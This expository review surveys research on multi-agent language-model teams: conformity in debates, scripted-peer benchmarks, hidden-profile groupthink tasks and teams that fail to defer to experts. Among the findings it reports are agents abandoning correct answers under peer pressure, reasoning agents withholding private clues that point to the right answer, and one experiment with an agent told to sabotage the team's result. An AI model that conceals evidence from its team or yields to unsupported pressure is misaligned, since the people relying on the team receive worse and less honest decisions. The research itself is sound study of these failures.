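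In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three agents, using every possible mix of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice after reading the others' responses. A majority vote decided the team's answer before and after the debate, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of discussion compared with voting alone. The questions came from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the percentage of correct team answers before and after debate for six of the ten mixes.

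| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

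Across all ten mixes, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonSenseQA. Many of the changes are within the standard errors, which range from about one to four points, and the all-GPT team's accuracy hardly changed. The drops of 8 to 12 points among the weaker models are harder to attribute to chance. On CommonSenseQA, abandoning the official answer is not always a mistake. For example, in a question about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, the options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart".

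Agents moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This comparison can be misleading, because a good model has more correct answers to lose. If agents start out right on 80 of 100 questions and change a fifth of their answers, right or wrong, they lose 16 correct answers and gain at most 4. But this can't fully explain the losses, because the all-Mistral team began with only a third of its MMLU answers right, so it had much more to gain than to lose, and it still lost nine points.

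An agent with the correct answer was most likely to abandon it when neither of the other two agents agreed, and the likelihood fell as more agents agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence. Lucky guesses could also explain at least part of the pattern, because a correct answer that no other agent reached is more likely to be a guess, and an agent gives up a guess easily whatever its peers do.

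The debate prompt may also contribute to the problem. It offers the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for "an updated answer", which comes close to telling the agent to change its answer. Wynn and colleagues tried a different prompt that promised a payoff only for correct answers and told agents to maximise it. Harmful changes did not become rarer, and in many cases they became more common. Paying for accuracy did reduce conformity among Franzen and Mader's human subjects, but describing a payoff to a model may not be equivalent to giving it one.

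### Which changes do the peers cause?

To separate the effect of peers from the effect of reconsidering alone, Hao and colleagues had each agent answer again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer. The agent saw no information about its peers in the first condition, their answers in the second, and their answers and reasoning in the third. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the analysis covers 1,040 on which they disagreed.

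Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when asked to reconsider alone. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone and then adopted a peer's answer on seeing it. That happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29.3%. These 960 cases were only 39.4% of the changes agents made after seeing their peers' answers. Without the solitary condition, researchers would have attributed the remaining changes to peer influence too.

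How often a model changes its answers when working alone depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its disputed answers alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see what its peers had said, it changed only 47.8%.

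Of the 960 cases of conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. There were fewer chances for correction, because 49.2% of the wrong agents that had kept their answers when alone had no correct peer to copy. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right agents with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and weighted the two groups so that they had equal numbers of allies. After weighting, wrong agents adopted a correct answer 33.1% of the time, and right agents gave up theirs 24.4% of the time. Both figures were about eight percentage points higher when reasoning was shown.

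Beneficial changes were more common because agents with the same support generally held right answers more firmly than wrong ones. With two allies, right agents gave way in 22.4% of cases and wrong agents in 34.0%. Perhaps the reasoning behind a right answer more often holds up when an agent rechecks it. Without allies, however, right agents gave way slightly more often than wrong ones, and when the peers explained their answers, right agents gave way 95.9% of the time and wrong agents 75.8%. Wynn and colleagues' finding about agents with no allies therefore holds even after the least stable answers are excluded.

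The advantage for corrections is small, and outside the main GPT-4o experiment it could be due to chance. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which compares mixed, all-correct and all-wrong peers, states the opposite conclusion in its title. The balance between correcting and misleading probably varies with the models and questions.

The peers' answers have a much larger effect. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and scripted the answers of its four peers. With no correct peer, the agent ended up right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. A single correct peer, opposed by three that agreed on a wrong answer, usually failed to persuade the agent. When the peers split evenly, there was no majority among them to follow, and the agent still found the right answer more than half the time. This suggests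 that the agent has some ability to recognise a correct answer when a peer gives it, but not enough to hold out against a clear majority.

These individual gains did not improve the team's decisions. On the disputed questions, agents were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. But the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions either way, because debate corrected 107 team answers and made 107 others wrong compared with solitary reconsideration. Debate also used 57% more tokens.

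Bad arguments can be more persuasive than bare assertions. In 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed vulnerable, it adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no explanation and 87.0% of the time when the peer gave a plausible but false one. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 20.0% and 37.2%. Compared with no explanation, generic text that contained no solution raised GPT-4o's rate to 78.2% but lowered DeepSeek's to 11.8%, so models differ in how they respond to empty explanations. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that wrong peers did more damage when they ran on more capable models. It attributes this to perceived expertise, but the stronger models may simply have argued the wrong case better.

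### When an agent ought to give way

Bayes' rule specifies how far an agent's belief should move when its peers disagree. The agent's new belief in an option should be proportional to its old belief multiplied by the probability of seeing the peers' responses if that option were correct.

Suppose an agent is 60% sure of A on a four-option question and divides the rest evenly, so that B starts at 13.3%. Three peers then say B. Each peer is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, 10% on each. If the peers are independent, the chance that all three say B is 0.7³ = 0.343 when B is right and 0.1³ = 0.001 when it is not. The belief in B should become

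(0.133 × 0.343) / (0.133 × 0.343 + 0.867 × 0.001) ≈ 98%.

If the peers are exact copies, their three answers amount to one, and the result is

(0.133 × 0.7) / (0.133 × 0.7 + 0.867 × 0.1) ≈ 52%.

A is then left with 33%, so this agent should switch to B in both cases, but how sure it should be afterwards differs. An agent that starts 80% sure of A should switch only if its peers are independent. Three independent peers should bring B to 96%, whereas three copies should leave A ahead by 57% to 33%.

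Peers' agreement is also weaker evidence when their mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer. If every peer who misses A chooses B, three independent peers answering B should make the 60%-sure agent only about 74% confident in B. Near-copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes, so both problems can occur together.

Debate makes matters worse by reducing whatever independence the agents had. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, unanimous wrong answers were between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. An agent that gives a second-round majority the same weight as a first-round majority counts some of the same evidence twice.

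Experimenters seldom tell an agent how reliable or independent its peers are, so it is hard to judge what the agent should have done. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying models' deference to users, avoids this problem by asking the model how likely a claim is, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. The researchers then use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief that follows from those estimates and compare it with the belief the model reports. This tests only consistency, so a model could pass while wrongly assuming that its peers were independent.

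Models also revise their beliefs poorly when no peers are involved. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) had models choose experiments and update their beliefs as results came in. After a few results, their beliefs were far from the exact Bayesian ones, which reduced their success at the task by at least 30%. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap. Some apparently social weaknesses in debate may therefore reflect a general weakness in weighing evidence.

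### Benchmarks with scripted peers

Most tests of conformity use scripted peers, much as Asch used accomplices. One of the best known is BenchForm (Weng et al., 2025). KAIROS, from the same year, varies how reliable the peers are and how much reason the agent has had to trust them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, reproduced the basic conformity effect on a larger scale, with 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size).

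Each model answered alone and was then told that four peer models had all given the same answer, which was wrong. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. In 84% to 89% of these cases, the model switched to the peers' answer, so the changes weren't just random. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, which inflates these figures. Among MMLU answers that the models had already kept after seeing one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned 14.7%.

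Conformity rates on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across individual models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found a similar spread in another test, from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model, so an average rate for "language models" is of little use to a developer. In Hussain and Nielbo's models, size did not predict conformity, but more accurate models conformed less. This link was strongest across school subjects. Models conformed most in the subjects where they were least accurate and least able to check an answer themselves.

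One correct dissenter lowered conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. This effect was much smaller than in Asch's experiments on people, where a truthful ally cut errors to a quarter of what they had been. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who just stated an answer, while those who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

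Telling agents to stand their ground can protect correct answers, but it can also keep agents from correcting wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo scored remedies on both resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps against wrong peers, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right. All five instructions that still demanded an immediate answer raised one and lowered the other. The strongest of the earlier ones, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hao and colleagues found the same problem when they prompted agents that were likely to switch answers to be independent. Harmful and helpful switches both became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably change.

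Step-by-step reasoning was the exception, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU. It did not raise both on GPQA or SimpleQA, where models often couldn't work out the answer. Unlike more firmly worded instructions, a derivation gives the agent something to check its peers' answers against.

### Removing the speaker

A conformity prompt contains both a claim that some peers hold a view and a wrong answer, usually printed several times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by keeping the wrong answer and removing the mention of peers.

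One study gave a model a multiple-choice question and read its answer from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. The study then inserted a block of text, asked the question again and compared the probabilities. In the main conditions, the text was six lines asserting whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely. The procedure involved no random sampling, so any change had to come from the inserted text. The study tested six open models on seven sets of questions and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

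| Text before the second answer | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is X", six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same claim in six different wordings, no speaker | 65.9% |
| "Person 1: The answer is X", and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people chatting about the answer | 66.8% |
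| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the claim had no speaker. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate at which models gave up correct answers, while attributing them to an expert panel added 12.9 points. As a control, asserting option E on a question that stops at D produced a rate close to that for neutral reminders, so an answer-like format alone does not explain the effect. The effect also persisted when Hu and Qu hid the options and had the models answer freely. In that setting, the models gave up 75.4% of their correct answers when shown the claim without a speaker, and the expert panel added only about two points.

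In a separate test on two of the models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. When the lines were attributed, one named speaker overturned 51.3% and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. The single unattributed line was therefore more effective than six speakers in agreement, the opposite of what one would expect if the models were counting votes.

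The models seemed to respond to whether the text looked like evidence. When Hu and Qu presented the wrong answer as a retrieved reference, models dropped 80.4% of their correct answers, about as many as for the expert panel. They still dropped 67.7% when it was presented as a "corrupted log". With two of the models, Hu and Qu varied only a short phrase describing the source, and calling the lines an unrelated random string reduced the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. Even with that label, the two models gave up about half of their correct answers, so they were still not judging their sources well.

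Some of the 66.5% is probably instability. When all six speakerless lines gave the *right* answer, models that had already chosen it still dropped it 25.7% of the time, which is hard to explain as following the lines. The models may also have treated the bare claim as the user's opinion, since a chat model's input normally comes from the user. The corrupted log makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

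The result is evidence against one human-like explanation, that agents yield to gain something like approval, because the effect should then have faded when there was no group to please. It is weaker evidence against the idea that agents treat others' answers as information, as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects partly did. People also come to believe claims they hear repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The models may share this tendency, but if that explains the result, the group has little to do with it.

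This gives some support to the design explanation, because a developer decides how peers' messages enter an agent's context and whether they look like evidence. Hu and Qu recommend that benchmarks first measure how often agents give up correct answers when the messages have no speaker, then attribute only the remainder to social influence. By that standard, the main figures from BenchForm-style tests are upper limits on the social effect.

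### Who is speaking still matters

Models do take the speaker into account. Batra and colleagues gave agents identical text and found that its influence changed substantially depending on whether they attributed it to another agent or to the agent reading it. A stated record of being right also carried more weight than professional status.

Group labels affect conformity even when they are arbitrary. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open models answer after seven peers had agreed on a wrong answer. Without labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. When assigned to "Group Blue", they conformed 16.4% of the time to a blue majority and 4.2% to a green one. People in a comparable experiment shifted in the same directions but by much more, from 32% to 58% with their own group and to 8% with the other. This is some of the better evidence for reading the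 models' conformity as human-like, because the colours carried no information about who was right.

In the same experiments, having an ally who gave the correct answer affected the model very differently from how it affects people. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct peer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. A correct peer from the majority's group made no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to 6.7% when peers had no group labels. It also removed most of the effects of those labels, which therefore seem closer to a shortcut than to a settled disposition.

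### Tests on newer models

Hu and Qu's six models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agent teams, and had to answer without reasoning. Greater size alone does not guarantee safety, since the speakerless rate within the Qwen family rose from 62.1% in the smallest model to 91.8% in the largest. Reasoning seems more likely to help, as it did for the models in the other experiments.

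Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) report the closest test on current models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word. In the sentence about the "_____ destruction of the rainforest", for example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". Each model filled in the blank 100 times. It then chose between its most frequent word and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that up to ten participants had all picked the word it chose less often when alone.

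All six models moved towards the group. With ten participants, the alternative word gained 49 percentage points on average if the model sometimes wrote it itself, 30 points if the model had never used it but it was close in meaning, and nothing if it was far off in meaning. For words the model sometimes used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift grew with group size up to five participants and then levelled off, whereas conformity among Asch's subjects levelled off at three opponents.

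A model that switches to another acceptable word hasn't made an error, so these shifts are weak evidence about whether models give up correct answers. The words that were far off in meaning are the closest match to Asch's lines, which were plainly the wrong length. The models resisted those words, whereas people in Asch's experiments followed the majority about a third of the time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that a group might still lead a model far from where it started through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not include a condition without a speaker, so nobody can tell from their data how much of the shift the participants caused.

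Professional judgement may be a harder test, because there is often no known correct answer. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) cast models, including GPT-6 and Claude, as auditors estimating figures such as a company's bad debts. Someone then told the agent, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Agents revised their estimates when the objection came from a senior partner, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not when it came from the client's finance chief. The speaker's role clearly mattered, since the objection was equally unsupported each time.

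Client pressure sways human auditors up to a point, but the agents mostly resisted it. When the challenge came with a hint of career benefits, they revised their estimates even less and called the offer a threat to their independence. Auditing rules warn about both client pressure and offers like this one. The agents may have learned these rules without the general principle behind them, that an estimate should change only when there is new evidence.

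Debate between strong models on questions with definite answers can be harmless yet add nothing. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026) describes a contest-winning system in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered separately and debated only where they disagreed. Combining their first answers raised accuracy from 72.0% to 79.5%, but further rounds of debate produced no net gain in correct answers. An earlier version used two copies of Gemini and one other model. Replacing the second copy with a model from a different family improved accuracy by exposing errors that the two copies had shared.

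## Groupthink tests: unshared facts and ignored experts

In a debate, every agent sees the same question, and the danger is that an agent with the right answer abandons it. A team can also fail when nobody starts with the right answer. Its members may together hold all the facts they need but never combine them, or one member may know far more than the others but have little influence on the result. Experiments with divided facts and planted experts suggest that agents mostly share too little and compromise too readily. Both failures look like groupthink, but there is much less evidence that agents hide their disagreement.

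### A hidden profile, worked through

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a typical hidden profile. Four agents act as leaders of a village that must evacuate after heavy rain. The villagers can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or up to North Hill. All four agents know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill's school lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Based on these facts, North Hill is the worst choice.

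Each agent is also given one fact that the others lack. One is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. A third is told that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck, which together rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by a driveway. The agent with the fact about the truck can't tell that it matters, and hasn't been told that the others lack it.

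Li and colleagues built a benchmark, HiddenBench, from 65 such tasks. They designed three by hand and adapted five from studies of people. The other 57 came from 200 candidates written by GPT-4.1. They kept those that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This selection guarantees a wide gap between the two conditions for GPT-4.1 before any discussion, but it doesn't determine how much discussion will narrow that gap.

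To check the three hand-made tasks, the researchers also gave them to groups of four people, who discussed them by online chat for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Own share of facts, before discussion | Own share of facts, after discussion | All the facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
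| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7%, by model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

People also fell well short, but discussion closed 54% of the gap between their first and last columns, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. Google's models did best of the 15, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 67.1% after discussion and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.0%. GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion.

Larger groups did worse, with discussion adding 35 percentage points for three agents and less than one for seven. However, Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each of the larger sizes, and every extra agent brought another fact the group needed. If each agent mentions its fact with probability 0.8, three agents produce the full set 51% of the time and seven agents only 21%. The decline could therefore occur even if larger groups were no more conformist.

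### Failing to ask, to tell or to weigh

An agent can let its team down by not asking what the others know, by not telling them what it knows, or by giving a fact the wrong weight once it has heard it. To separate weighing from the other two, Li and colleagues made every agent begin by stating all its facts. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The starting figures are oddly low, given what Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on the full benchmark, so the gains may be overstated. The final figures still show that both models could reason from the facts once they had them all. When a "secretary" agent instead summarised the discussion after each round, GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%. A summary can't supply facts that nobody has mentioned. (Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, at 71.3%.)

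Forced disclosure makes asking unnecessary, so it can't show whether agents failed to ask or failed to tell. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. On the three hand-made tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when the prompt warned agents that their information differed, and to 46.7% when it told them to share everything. That still left about half of the gap between the original score and the 73.3% it reached with all the facts. The standard prompt also asked for replies of only one or two sentences. Part of the failure to tell therefore came from the prompt's design, which gave agents little room to list their facts and no particular reason to.

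Most of the evidence about agents asking each other for facts comes from transcripts. Agents in the more successful teams pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked what else their teammates knew. Agents in weaker teams agreed on a choice early, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town".

Some agents also share facts selectively. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave agents a fixed format in which each could post a recommendation and at most one private clue per round. Models that reason before answering tended to post clues that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model without such reasoning, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question but used it less well. Better reasoning may help a team weigh its facts while making its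 members less likely to share them. People also favour evidence for their first preference in these tasks, which gives some support to reading this behaviour as human-like.

Errors in weighing facts are easiest to see when an experimenter controls the list of facts. For *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 decision problems with twelve facts each: five supporting the right option, three supporting a rival and four irrelevant. They varied which facts all four agents held and which only one held, without changing the wording. A separate model call then chose an option after receiving a list of the facts, each labeled with the names of the agents who held it. In the classic hidden profile, where the misleading facts are the shared ones, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The models had given extra weight to facts that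 many agents held, even though the agents shared those facts only because the experimenters had given them to everyone.

That weighting makes sense for independent observations, but these reports, like the agreement of several copies of one model, had a single source.

In free discussions on HiddenBench, models that decided from the full transcript were less accurate than models that received no notes. No method of summarising the discussions did better than another, because most of the useful evidence had never come up.

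### Getting the facts out

Because the main obstacle is getting agents to share what they know, fairly simple procedures can remove much of it. Li and colleagues tested one in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The instructions did not mention that the agents had different information, but accuracy on the 18 tasks still rose from below 20% to between 73% and 80% for three models.

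Adding a dissenter is less dependable. Instructing one agent to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on the small task set, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The disruption apparently does more harm than good when a team already pools its facts.

Babu and colleagues use a program to direct the agents' conversation. After each message, the agents report how likely they consider each answer, and the program estimates how much they disagree, how repetitive the discussion has become and whether the last message added evidence. It then has one agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. Requests for facts go to whichever agent has spoken least. Across 12 models, the best version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order.

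That version used fixed rules, and it did slightly better than versions in which a language model or a trained network chose the next step. Removing the step that draws out quiet agents hurt performance most, followed by removing the step that asks for new evidence. So the program helps mainly by asking the questions that agents neglect to ask. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 43.1% when agents spoke in a fixed order and 100% when the program controlled the discussion. These gains require extra computation, because the program may simulate several possible next moves before choosing one.

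What agents pass on also matters. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B on HiddenBench under several communication rules. The last column gives each team's token use as the number of lone agents that would use the same number of tokens.

| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Cost in lone agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
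| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| A shared record of everyone's facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 |

A single agent with every fact and an equal budget scored 94.2%, so dividing the facts did not hurt the team that forwarded only bare facts. In the debates, agents passed on conclusions drawn from partial information, and their teammates adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they were missing. In one run with the shared record, another agent's argument misled a member even though it could see every fact.

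Models also seem able to learn to share information separately from learning to reason. He and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on those of its own opening messages that covered the sender's private facts, without using correct answers as labels. In one version of this training, on tasks like HiddenBench's, the agents became no more accurate alone, but their team gained 17.7 points on problems that individual agents could solve both before and after training.

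These results may not carry over fully to other tasks, because in HiddenBench the private facts are nearly always the useful ones. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.3% when it saw only the private facts, about 70% when it saw all the facts and 5.6% when it saw only the shared ones. A rule that favours rare information will therefore score well on this benchmark whether or not rarity is a good guide in general. On their own test problems, where private facts were as likely to mislead as to help, keeping the rarest facts did no better than keeping a random selection (64.0% against 64.5% for the same model). Forwarding only private facts also requires knowing which facts are private, and in a working team nobody labels them. Procedures that bring out everything relevant, including the shared evidence, are safer to copy.

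### When one agent knows more

A team whose members differ in expertise should have an easier job, because it only needs to identify its expert and listen to them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises from organisational psychology. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon ranks 15 items by importance. Lost at Sea sets the same task after a yacht fire. A team's error is the sum of the differences between its rank for each item and the official rank from NASA or the US Coast Guard. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the shared information is misleading.

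Teams of four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both, talked for four rounds. One agent had all the expert information. In some runs the prompt identified this agent to the team, in wording the researchers had tuned to encourage deference. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's alone.

| Task | Expert not named | Expert named |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 79% | 82% |
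| Lost at Sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student Body President | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert made no detectable difference on any of these, with standard errors of 8 to 19 points, so the teams' problem was not an inability to identify the expert. Naming experts may help when knowledge is spread across the team. When each agent was the expert on one presidential candidate, naming the experts cut the excess error from 66% to 17%, perhaps because agents with separate subjects have less to compromise over.

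In one NASA Moon Survival transcript, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro count proposals for a middle position, concessions by the expert and deference to the expert in 30 transcripts per task. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 94% of the time. Teams that proposed more middle positions tended to make larger errors relative to the expert (a correlation of 0.55 for NASA Moon Survival and 0.69 for Student Body President), as did teams whose expert conceded more (0.58 and 0.61). Teams that deferred more to the expert tended to make smaller errors (−0.44 and −0.68). The correlations for Lost at Sea were in the same direction but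 were not statistically significant.

These are correlations within transcripts, so they don't establish the direction of cause. An expert who argues badly, for example, will attract more counter-proposals and less deference. Averaging also explains why teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to eight agents. If every member has equal weight, the expert's share falls from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight. Equal weighting also limits the harm that one bad member can do, and teams lost little accuracy when the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result.

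The paper's evidence from newer models is weaker than its headline figures suggest. Pappu and colleagues also gave mixed teams, some including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five standard tests. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect selector, which picks a correct agent whenever there is one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, that selector would score 47.5%, while the team scored 28% and the best single model 29%. When the prompt named the most expert agent for each question, the team's score rose to 36%. With that help, teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests and trailed it by half a point on the other.

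Naming an expert for each question reveals a lot about the right answer, because the researchers chose the expert by looking at who had answered correctly. The contrast with the survival exercises may also reflect the task, since a team can always settle on a middle position in a ranking, which a question with one right answer usually doesn't allow.

Pappu and colleagues note that human teams, unlike the agents, generally match their best member once they know who it is. They suspect that the agents compromise because the models were trained to be agreeable. They did not test this, which would require comparing the trained models with versions from before that training.

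### The outcome of groupthink, or the process?

Groupthink in Janis's sense requires members to suppress their doubts, but most experiments with agents measure only the decision, so the suppression has to be inferred.

*GILCID*, a framework that Lin and colleagues presented to the Cognitive Science Society in 2026, is explicitly designed to measure groupthink. It draws on the classical theory and on experiments with people. Its five measures cover groupthink and three phenomena that often accompany it: polarisation, in which a group moves towards a more extreme position; the spiral of silence, in which people with minority views stop voicing them; and pressure to conform. Lin and colleagues report human-like dynamics that shift both the groups' decisions and the positions agents express. They also examine the influence of task type, group size and authority within the group, and propose two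 remedies that need no retraining. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that labelling some agents as authorities made groupthink stronger.

Shifts in decisions and stated positions don't establish what caused them, and agents could also converge because they treat each other's messages as evidence. Zhong, Fang and colleagues raise this difficulty in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*. The spiral is usually explained by fear of isolation, which does not obviously apply to language models, so they ask whether purely statistical text generation could produce the same pattern.

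Mansuri and colleagues come closest to testing self-censorship. In each round they recorded an agent's public answer and also asked it separately, telling it that nobody would see the reply. Let *c* be the proportion of cases in which an agent that had privately disagreed with the majority goes on to state the majority's answer. Let *a* be the proportion of those cases in which its private answer has changed as well. Finally, let *γ* be the net rate at which agents that speak openly and meet disagreement move to the right answer. When almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by

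1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The correct minority therefore grows only if *c* is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6, this limit is about 55% when *a* = 0.5 and 40% when *a* = 0.9. The data fit reasonably well. On three of the four sets of tasks, teams across nine models gained less from discussion the further *c* was above their limit.

Mansuri and colleagues call *c* the rate of withholding, but it includes agents that the discussion has persuaded. Self-censorship is only the part in which the private answer stays the same, *c*(1 − *a*). For models that reason before answering, *a* was high, so there was little self-censorship. In a further test on four models, making agents always state their private answer improved the results only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public as in private.

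Turning reasoning off lowered *a* and made discussion more useful, but step-by-step reasoning helped Hussain and Nielbo's models resist peers who were wrong on MMLU. This may be because an MMLU question contains what a model needs to check an answer. In a hidden profile, careful reasoning from the shared facts leads to the wrong option.

A private answer is also just another output, and a model that reads the same discussion twice may well give the same answer both times, whatever it is told about the audience. But telling agents to value cohesion, which Janis considered the root of groupthink, made them state the majority's answer in public more often, and telling them to be honest made them do so less. Something like the pressure Janis described can arise in a team of agents, at least when a developer writes it into the prompt.

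An agent can also be prompted to show directive leadership, another condition in Janis's model. Bai and colleagues simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and one agent, the chair, made the decision. The medical evidence was identical in every run. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs when it had no assigned character, and in 93% when instructed to decide quickly and dismiss objections. When the prompt described only an autocratic personality, without rules of conduct, the chair still decided faster than usual, but it did not ignore warning signs or drop its backup plans.

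## Experiments on effort and responsibility in teams

A team can also fall short because its members put in too little work (social loafing), or because each of them leaves a problem to someone else (diffusion of responsibility). Researchers often merge these two claims, but one can occur without the other. If eight programmers each work as hard as they can on their own part of a program and nobody runs the finished product, responsibility has diffused without any loafing. Experiments on agents provide fairly good evidence that in some teams no one takes responsibility for certain problems, but little evidence that agents work less because others are present.

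### Better for the client, worse for everyone else

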